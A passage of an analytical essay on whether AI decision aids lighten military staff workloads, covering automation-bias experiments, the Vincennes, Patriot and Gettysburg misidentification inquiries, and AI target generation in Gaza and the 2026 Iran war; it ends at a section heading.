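In another exercise that month, army strategists drafted American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Taiwan appeared in neither the students' work nor Donovan's output, and the instructor had to point out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models, because of their design, cannot reason about situations without precedent. One exercise with a 2024 model is not enough to establish this, especially since the students also missed Taiwan and a broader question might have led the model to include it. A more modest lesson is that when a staff asks a model to develop the staff's draft,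 the result may still omit what the staff overlooked.

Little public evidence exists on how often language models omit or invent details in military summaries. The best evidence on omissions comes from summaries of scientific texts. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. The models often dropped the limits on a finding, turning a result about one group of patients into a claim about patients in general. The odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people, and most models still overgeneralised when told to be accurate. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. In an intelligence summary, the same kind of omission could turn "three vehicles moved north at dawn" into "enemy forces are moving north".

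The organisers of DASH-3 watched for made-up information in the AI tools' output and saw none. The tools had an advantage because they worked from a fixed set of documents that people had already checked. Ohlund still warned about language models that have not learned military jargon and acronyms. Real intelligence reports are also less tidy than a prepared briefing.

Omissions in a summary are harder to catch than made-up claims. A reader who doubts a claim can check it against the original reports, but finding a missing fact means reading all of those reports, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

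### Where the work goes

Some of the load moves from finding things to verifying them. This helps when checking is much quicker than the original work. An officer can confirm in seconds that an aircraft has enough fuel for a proposed route, and a second program can do it even faster. Noticing that a plan leaves out the weather or a shortage of missiles takes longer, because the officer has to think through the problem to see what is missing. It also takes more expertise, so the work may shift from many junior staff to a few experienced people who were already busy.

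Some officers will still assess the threat themselves, even with an AI-generated assessment in hand. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

Advice can also create work. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), a program suggested drone operators' next action. The researchers recognised that the suggestions were extra work, and predicted only that their benefits would offset it. Operators believed they could manage 7.54 drones on average with the program and 6.83 without it, but their real limit may be different.

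Another part of the load moves from reading to choosing. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a person would need almost 17 hours to look through one tool's output. The tools ranked their solutions so that crews could start at the top. Ohlund argues that having many options helps when the situation changes. A bomber may have several approaches, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling or jamming, and one may remain open after another has closed.

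With a ranked list, though, the software does most of the choosing. If 70% of the plans are valid and the errors are independent, the chance that the top three are all valid is only 34%. If 97% are valid, the chance is 91%. Good ranking would improve these odds, but a mistake that runs through every plan, such as an outdated count of missiles, would leave the commander with three plans that share the same flaw.

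AI also shifts load between the commander and the staff. Someone has to prepare the data, as the company with the best DASH-3 tool did, and keep them current as units move and stocks run down. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that officers and industry experts at a 2025 conference stressed how much data and how many people are needed to support AI. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical specialists did this prototyping during the war with Iran, working beside the staff of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. A smaller headquarters may have no such specialists.

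Faster staff work can send more decisions up to the commander. Ohlund wants software to prepare a "menu of decisions" for the right commander faster than ever before. A slow staff limits how many proposals reach the commander in an hour. Without this limit, decisions can pile up for the commander even if the staff's own work gets easier.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, saw similar problems in factories and aircraft. She argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more its success may depend on the people who run it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. These are often the hardest tasks and may have little to do with one another.

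Suppose an officer deals with 60 easy tracks an hour at 20 seconds each and 15 hard ones at two minutes each, which takes 50 minutes. Software that handles the easy tracks leaves 30 minutes of work. If the headquarters then doubles the number of tracks it follows, the officer has 30 hard ones to decide, which takes the full hour.

Bainbridge argued that people who supervise automated decisions are given "an impossible task". An organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to make sure it is making them well. The supervisor cannot repeat the computer's calculations in time, and can only judge whether its answers look acceptable. Bainbridge's argument applies more to a threat score built from hundreds of measurements than to a plan with a few facts that an officer can check separately.

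Watching a reliable machine is also dull. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

When the machine fails, the supervisor has to take over in an unusual situation that needs more skill than normal, but has had less practice. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled industrial plants by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An officer who has only approved a program's outputs lacks this feel, and an incoming missile leaves no time to acquire it. Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants relied on people who had learned to run them by hand. Armed forces are in a similar position while their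 senior officers still remember planning without AI.

*The Ironies of Automation* remains influential, but some later writers put more weight on what people contribute. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault to control, even though few of their solutions would work without that variation. An officer who departs from the usual procedure may be making a mistake, or may have noticed something the designers did not expect.

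Experiments support the concern about lost situation awareness. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people an expert system, a program that applies experts' rules, for a navigation task. After the program failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness largely to people passively receiving answers instead of actively working out the situation, and found that people stayed more aware when they kept more control. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber examined intermediate levels of automation and found that people had trouble resuming manual work mainly after using aids that carried out actions for them.

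### When a good aid fails

A German experiment shows both the relief that an aid can bring and the cost when it fails. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When an alarm went off, the students had to identify the fault, order the right repair and keep the oxygen level steady in the meantime, along with two side tasks. After a first session without help, three groups of 14 students each received a different aid:

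- One aid named the fault.
- Another named the fault and listed what to do.
- The most automated aid also carried out the actions once the student had confirmed them.

A fourth group continued without an aid. In the fifth and last session, everyone worked by hand again.

While the aids worked, correct diagnoses rose from 81–86% to about 100% in the three groups that had them, but only from 87% to 91% in the group without one. Students with the most automated aid reported the largest fall in workload and did better on a side task that depended on memory. These results are better evidence that automation can lower the load than anything the Air Force has published.

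In the last session, when the aids were gone, students who had used either of the simpler aids controlled the oxygen better than in the first session, while those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse. No group became worse at diagnosing faults. The students seem to have missed practice only in the part of the job the machine had done for them.

Near the end of the fourth session, every aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. It misled 18 of the 42 students who had an aid, while only one of the 14 students without an aid got the same fault wrong. The most automated aid misled five students and the other two misled six and seven, so letting people choose or carry out the response gave no visible protection against a wrong diagnosis. With such small groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. But the result is a reason not to assume that a commander who chooses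 the response is safe from a wrong label.

Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Those who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it moved on at their usual pace. A log of an officer's clicks could therefore show a complete review when the officer had taken in very little.

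The design of the approval step may also matter. Students with the most automated aid ordered repairs after about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the others, and skipped more of the hardest checks, even though all three aids gave the same diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by Bernd Lorenz and colleagues, people with a highly automated aid spent more time checking it than people with a simpler one did. The highly automated aid gave users a fixed period to veto its action, so approving it quickly saved no time.

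Manzey and colleagues then tested the most automated aid on 88 more students. A wrong diagnosis misled nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail and two of the 44 who had. The experiments lasted hours, while officers may use the same system for years, and the researchers think the experiments may understate the loss of skill.

### When the total load falls

AI reduces the total load when the time it saves on each item outweighs any increase in the number of items. Suppose a staff used to make n plans by hand, at m minutes each, and now reviews N plans from a program. Each review takes v minutes, and a share e of the plans need r minutes of repair. The staff has less work only if

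N × (v + e × r) < n × m.

In DASH-2, crews made three plans in about 16 minutes, or one every 5.3 minutes. If a check takes two minutes, and 30% of the program's plans take as long to repair as a new plan takes to make, each plan takes about 3.6 minutes on average. Reviewing and repairing three plans then takes 11 minutes instead of 16, but doing so for all ten of the program's plans takes 36. If only 3% need repair, ten plans still take about 22 minutes. The two-minute check is an assumption, but the example shows why better accuracy alone may not lighten the load when the number of plans more than triples.

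AI is most likely to ease the commander's load when it filters material that nobody would have read, or does routine work that people can check quickly. The number of items that reach people must also stay manageable, and if the software fails, they must still have enough time to understand the situation before they act. Summaries fit these conditions when an occasional omission does little harm, but fit them poorly when one missing sentence could change a decision to attack, because a careful officer would still have to read the full reports.

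Headquarters can also undo the reduction in workload by cutting staff or demanding more output. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, more than twice the tempo of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Commanders may have good reasons to want this speed, since a mobile launcher can drive away and an opponent with similar software will speed up too. But if they use all the time saved to make more decisions, the people in the headquarters stay as busy as before and have less time for each decision.

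## What went wrong when air-defence crews had seconds to decide?

For decades, air-defence crews have relied on software to track and label aircraft, and they may have only a minute or two to accept or reject a label. Official inquiries have reconstructed several of their worst mistakes: those made by the crews of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* in 1988, US Army Patriot missile batteries in 2003, and the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* in 2024.

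The software on *Vincennes* and in the Patriot batteries used fixed rules rather than machine learning, so these cases cannot show how often a modern classifier mislabels an aircraft. Crews using a trained classifier would still face the same short deadlines, depend on the same transponders and see a similar symbol on a screen. After an accident, however, investigators would find a trained classifier's criteria harder to inspect than Patriot's rules.

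All these crews used identification friend or foe (IFF), the military form of the transponder query. Some reply codes are reserved for military aircraft, and others are open to any aircraft. If an aircraft doesn't reply, it may be hostile, or the equipment at either end may have failed.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighter jets. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

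Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded radar data and many of the operators' actions, but not those at the consoles of the captain and his closest advisers. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares these recordings with what the crew remembered. Distances below are in nautical miles, and times are in Greenwich Mean Time.

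| Time | What the system recorded | What the crew said and did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track 47 miles away, sending a code that airliners use | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, at 6,160 feet, same code | The identification supervisor reported a military code and a possible F-14 fighter, and a colleague added "F-14" to the large display |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told headquarters it would fire at 20 miles unless the fighter turned away. An officer called out that it might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this |
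| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain held fire, and the warnings continued |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending, and the captain decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Two missiles left the ship |

The aircraft climbed throughout and never sent a military code. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

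The report that Flight 655 was an F-14 probably began with a real signal from another aircraft. To read a transponder, the identification supervisor had to place an electronic gate over the aircraft's position, and the gate did not follow the aircraft automatically. He left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while Flight 655 flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far, so he could have received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, and his indicator would have shown it as if it came from the airliner.

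The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose own console showed the aircraft climbing. Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the coordinator was convinced an F-14 was attacking and, under stress, unconsciously distorted new information to fit. The conditions were certainly stressful. One of the ship's guns had jammed, a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the floor, and the internal voice circuit was so busy that people had trouble getting messages across. The coordinator also thought the officer in charge of his team was weak, and he took over some of the leadership himself and was shouting by the end.

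The two specialists arrived and made their diagnosis after the hearings had closed. The report also offers a simpler explanation, that the coordinator read out distances and his listeners took them for heights, or that he confused the two numbers himself. He remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away, which would fit. Distances of 11, 10 and 9 miles, heard as thousands of feet, would sound like a steady descent.

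Several crew members also misremembered the aircraft's height as 7,800 feet, which it reached about half a minute after the missile hit it. The mistake soon became the official account. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

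The crew also had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman control centre in one week that July. A crew judging by the aircraft that ships had challenged would expect a fighter, even if an airliner was more likely among all the aircraft in the sky. The crew needed the base rate for aircraft flying from Bandar Abbas towards a ship during a gun battle, but nobody had that figure.

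The captain of USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft harmless based on its path past his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and past experience. His judgement shows that the available evidence could support the right answer. But his ship was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. He criticised the captain's air-warfare adviser for passing it on without looking at the display in front of him. The adviser had testified that the reports came from people he knew to be reliable. Crowe thought the altitude was unlikely to have settled the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. He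 also argued that the captain would have had to treat an "assumed hostile" aircraft the same way even without the F-14 label.

If Crowe was right, the crew's default label did more damage than their misreading of the data. Fogarty's own opinions partly support Crist. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, and wrote that a captain relying only on the system's data "might not have engaged". Rogers had already let the aircraft come ten miles closer than he first intended, which gave the crew about another minute and a half, but nobody used that time to correct the mistaken altitude.

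### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

In a common account of the disaster, the Aegis system was right and the crew overruled it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University study, that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The West Point study, whose first author is also Kahn, similarly treats the case as algorithm aversion.

According to the US Department of Defense report, Aegis measured the aircraft's position, speed and height and recorded its transponder code, but did not identify the type of aircraft. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to do so, and the radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. An operator first labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", and another crew member added "F-14".

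Aegis recorded Flight 655 correctly, but people misreported it. The data were consistent with an airliner but did not prove that it was one, because any aircraft can send the type of code that Flight 655 was sending, and American forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use such codes and follow civil air routes.

The case does not fit algorithm aversion well either, because the crew had no "airliner" output to reject. The adviser neglected a correct height reading, but apparently did not know that it contradicted his colleagues. The crew also believed some of the ship's own equipment when it seemed to show a military code. The case is better evidence of how a team's expectations can spread than of distrust in machines. The Navy responded with TADMUS, a research programme on decisions under stress.

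### The Patriot batteries, 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. These missiles home in on radar transmissions, so the crew had reason to fear for their lives. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

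The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains why Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot's computer compared each object's flight path and other characteristics, including any IFF reply, with programmed criteria. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many such missiles in use around the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began to descend towards its base. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria would have produced fewer false alarms, at some risk of missing an unexpected weapon.

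Several other sources of information had also failed:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. A reply in the encrypted military code would have prevented the label.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. If the Tornado's whole transponder had lost power, however, these codes might not have helped.
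- The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Crews had practised recognising general types of threat more than spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained, while the inquiry calls them fully trained, and both could be true.

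Whether the crew showed automation bias is debatable. They made a commission error by acting on a wrong label, but they had little evidence of how accurate the system was and almost nothing to check its label against. The inquiry found that they had followed the rules of engagement. The Army had built much of the excessive trust into the rules, training and software it gave them. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but they would have risked their lives on the chance that the label was wrong, with no clear reason to doubt it.

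Later in the same campaign, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White, as he returned to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). This time the system had labelled the aircraft a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary gives no timeline for this case. The summary also mentions a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

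The board identified three main weaknesses. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and airborne radars did not share and match their tracks as well as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few missiles and a great many friendly aircraft.

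Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counts eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or more than 4,500 for every missile. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, crews had millions of chances to mislabel a friendly aircraft.

Crews made nine correct engagements and two wrong ones, so 18% were wrong. That figure is closer to what a crew needs to know when a threat symbol appears than the rate per flight, which was about one wrong engagement in 20,000. The label in the Tornado case may have been even less reliable. The board's summary mentions no anti-radiation missile fired at a Patriot battery, and if Iraq fired none, every such label in that war was false.

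### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, American jets were returning to the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* after attacking Houthi forces in Yemen. The crew of *Gettysburg*, the cruiser that coordinated the carrier group's air defence, mistook one for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down. They fired at a second and narrowly missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe the findings of a 152-page investigation that the Navy released a year later.

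The trouble began hours before the launch, when the ship lost Link 16 from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Ships and aircraft use this data network to share their positions. The Houthis responded to the American strikes sooner than expected, with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the captain of *Gettysburg*, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise concerns.

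The cruiser's helicopter was landing as the jets came back, so the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage until shortly before they fired. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Observers on *Gettysburg* believed that all the friendly jets had landed, and the two that the ship later fired on were tagged "unknown".

The cruiser fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The crew of the first jet watched a missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. At about the same time, a military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly symbols where the display had shown a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The staff's watch officer did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

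The ship's IFF had failed in several ways during the deployment, but the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. This belief could make a missing IFF reply seem like stronger evidence of a missile than it was. Suppose an enemy missile never answers an IFF query, and a friendly jet fails to answer 1% of the time. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a fault loses half of the friendly replies, silence is only about twice as likely from a missile. A crew that doesn't know about the fault overestimates the strength of the evidence by a factor of about 50.

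The investigators held the captain responsible and called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", given all the information available to him. But they found that he had low situation awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that people at several levels could have prevented the attack. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough.

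The equipment problem went beyond one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the flaw in how IFF worked with other systems was "across the board", and another said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. No one in these accounts blames a trained classifier.

### Army and Navy doctrine

In their Georgetown study, Kahn and colleagues argue that an organisation's rules and training can create automation bias. They compare Patriot and Aegis because the two systems offer similar levels of automation. At the lowest level, a person identifies tracks. At the second, the software identifies them. At the third, the software also picks out and reports threats, but a person decides whether to fire. At the highest level, the software fires unless a person stops it.

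The Army and Navy used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode for Patriot, since a ballistic missile leaves very little time to respond. Critics said the training relied on rote drills. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, but Kahn and colleagues conclude that the operators had in effect handed control to the machine. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each track, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and warned in a 1991 manual that IFF might malfunction.

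This could explain why a Patriot crew accepted a wrong label while the *Vincennes* crew neglected correct data. The study appeared in November 2024, a month before the *Gettysburg* incident, so the incident is a useful test of that explanation. If sailors learn from Navy doctrine to doubt their equipment, a Navy crew should be more likely to question a missing IFF reply. The *Gettysburg* crew instead assumed that its failing equipment was working, which resembles the Army's problem in 2003.

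The evidence better supports another part of the explanation, which is that a service that leaves identification to people depends on how well they work together. The investigators found serious failures of teamwork on *Gettysburg*. Kahn and colleagues also say that neither approach removes the risk. Their argument is therefore more convincing as a claim that doctrine influences errors than as a way to predict which error a crew will make.

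The services also differ less than they seem to. The same 1991 Navy manual says that if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who applies that rule treats the lack of a correct reply much as Patriot's computer did. A similar rule may have applied in 2024. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog post and not an official account, argues that a ship under attack that night had to engage anything it could not positively identify as friendly. Having a person decide adds little protection if that person must follow the same rule as the computer and lacks the same data.

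The crews' different missions further complicate the comparison. Patriot crews were mainly defending against ballistic missiles, which gave the Army good reason to automate. The crew of *Vincennes* was fighting boats while assessing an aircraft, and the crew of *Gettysburg* had just been through a missile attack. There are too few accidents to separate the effects of doctrine from those of the task, the equipment and the people on watch.

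### What a few accidents can prove

An accident can show that a particular failure is possible. The experienced crew of *Vincennes* reported a descent while their own system recorded a climb. In the Tornado case, a person's approval failed to stop a wrong label, and *Gettysburg* shows that failures of this kind did not end with the older systems. A good inquiry can also rule out an explanation. The recordings in Fogarty's inquiry ruled out the theory that the airliner had dived.

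Accident inquiries cannot show how often such failures happen, because they examine only the engagements that went wrong. Aegis crews in the Red Sea have also had many successes. By the time of the *Gettysburg* incident, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and more than 30 American surface warships took part in the fighting. To estimate an error rate, researchers would need to know how many friendly aircraft these ships tracked, how many they mislabelled and how often someone noticed the mistake in time.

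A commander can also make the mistake of holding fire. In 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired on and hit the frigate USS *Stark*, and the Navy then told its captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. Rogers had *Stark* in mind a year later, when he had to decide whether to fire on Flight 655. A rule that would have saved Flight 655 might have led to deaths on another ship, so studying only the wrongful shootings would make such a rule look better than it was.

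Hindsight also makes the important evidence easier to find, because investigators know which number on the screen mattered, while a crew has to pick it out from everything else. Inquiries can also differ in how they assign blame. Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone involved in killing 290 civilians, while the *Gettysburg* investigators condemned a decision that killed nobody. The cases differed in their facts, but also in the period, the victims and the political pressures on the Navy.

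The most useful missing evidence would come from crews that nearly made the same mistake but stopped. The *Gettysburg* crew targeted a third Super Hornet that night but did not fire. Finding out what stopped them, whether a corrected label, a radio call or one sailor's doubt, could teach us as much about human review as studying the missile launches.

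## What happens when software proposes targets by the thousand?

An air-defence crew has a minute or two to judge one aircraft. A staff planning air strikes usually has longer for each target, but software can now propose far more targets than the staff has time to examine. Commanders decide how many targets to attack and how closely to check each one, so a hurried review may result from an order as much as from the reviewer's psychology.

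This possibility complicates the two campaigns with the most public evidence, Israel's in Gaza from 2023 and the American one in Iran in 2026.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military has used two systems linked to large numbers of targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine*, Lavender scores people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants.

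The Gospel's output is better established because Israeli officers have discussed it openly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that the software produced 100 a day during the 2021 war, and that the army attacked about half of them.

Abraham's account of Lavender relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and spoke anonymously. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he spent about 20 seconds on a target,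 mainly to confirm that it was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their fighting ranks.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The sources said its mistakes included police and civil-defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a militant's old phone. Most of these people would also be men. Even if one wrong name in ten belonged to a woman, removing the women would cut the error rate only from 10% to about 9%. Paying closer attention for those 20 seconds would not have helped much, because the officer was not looking at evidence that could reveal the other mistakes.

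The Israeli military denied the account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. In June 2024 it said that an analyst also reviews the Gospel's recommendations before other officers decide whether to approve an attack. It later told *The Washington Post* that, if anything, such tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

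Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by a data-science chief in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. He described software that started from known members of an armed group and found other people who resembled them, and he said that people made the final decisions. The lecture supports the claim that such a classifier existed, but not the claim about 20-second reviews. *The Guardian* published a matching account on the same day as *+972*, but it relied on the same six officers, so it does not independently confirm the report.

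Some of the disagreement is about the law more than the facts. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, argued in 2024 that neither system is unlawful in itself and that legality depends on how people use it. His argument doesn't settle what officers did in the first weeks of the war. Six people may not be typical of an army, and written procedures don't show what staff did under pressure. Records of how long reviewers spent on each target, and how many they rejected, could settle much of the dispute, but the Israeli military has not published them.

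The evidence that commanders loosened the rules for attacks is stronger. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, even when the target was an ordinary fighter. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. Abraham's sources had given a similar figure of 15 to 20 civilians for a strike on a junior militant.

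### A reviewer's bias or a commander's rule?

The officer with 20 seconds for each target may not have had automation bias. According to the sources, staff knew that the software was wrong about one time in ten, and the army had decided to accept that error rate. A much more sceptical officer who followed the same procedure would have approved almost the same names.

Bias could still have affected the people who made the rule. If commanders believed that the software was right 99% of the time when the sample showed 90%, they relied on it too much. If they knew the true figure and accepted it, they chose how many innocent people to put at risk. Better knowledge of AI would not have changed that choice, which people would have to challenge on moral and legal grounds.

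The sample measured accuracy at one threshold, the score a person needed to count as a militant. Abraham's sources described pressure from above for more targets, and the army could have produced more by lowering that threshold. Doing so would usually raise the share of mistakes. Anyone who still cited 90% afterward would have been relying on a figure that no longer applied.

A force could test whether the review procedure or automation bias leads reviewers to approve wrong targets. It could plant known mistakes among the targets, then give one group of reviewers several minutes and the original intelligence, and another group 20 seconds and a summary. If the first group caught many more mistakes, the procedure would be the main problem, and training reviewers to resist automation bias would do little to fix it. If the first group still approved the wrong targets, automation bias would be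 a better explanation.

Some commanders may deliberately shorten the review because they see it as an obstacle. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, who led Unit 8200 when the war began, described people as a "human bottleneck" both in finding new targets and in approving them. That is a fair description of the limits on human attention, but human review may also be the only check on the software's output.

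### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, puts the number of American strikes at 13,500 and reports that Maven supported almost all of them.

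Estimates of how much Maven raised the pace depend on the comparison. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports that the first day's total was ten times what staff could process before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry compare the pace with that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq and put it at more than double. Neither comparison includes how long anyone spent checking the targets. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but several teams can share the work, and staff usually prepare many of an opening day's targets well in advance.

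The Pentagon presented the pace as a success. Its AI chief, Stanley (2026), testified to Congress in May that the war was validating the department's approach. He cited a fourfold rise in users and faster coordination of targeting in the Middle East. These measure use and speed, not how often a target was wrong.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that officers had "exceedingly small" windows to review the intelligence and confirm that a target was military. He also thought leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, according to Axios's sources, the head of US Central Command had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

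Besides checking that a target is correctly labelled, reviewers have to judge whether it should be attacked. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British practice a legal adviser considers whether an attack would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still anger a country whose help the attacker needs. Summers argues that Western forces cannot keep their present form of human oversight at machine speed and will have to redesign it.

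Public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures measure object recognition in images, and the worst known mistake of the Iran war seems to have had a different cause.

### How a school stayed on the target list

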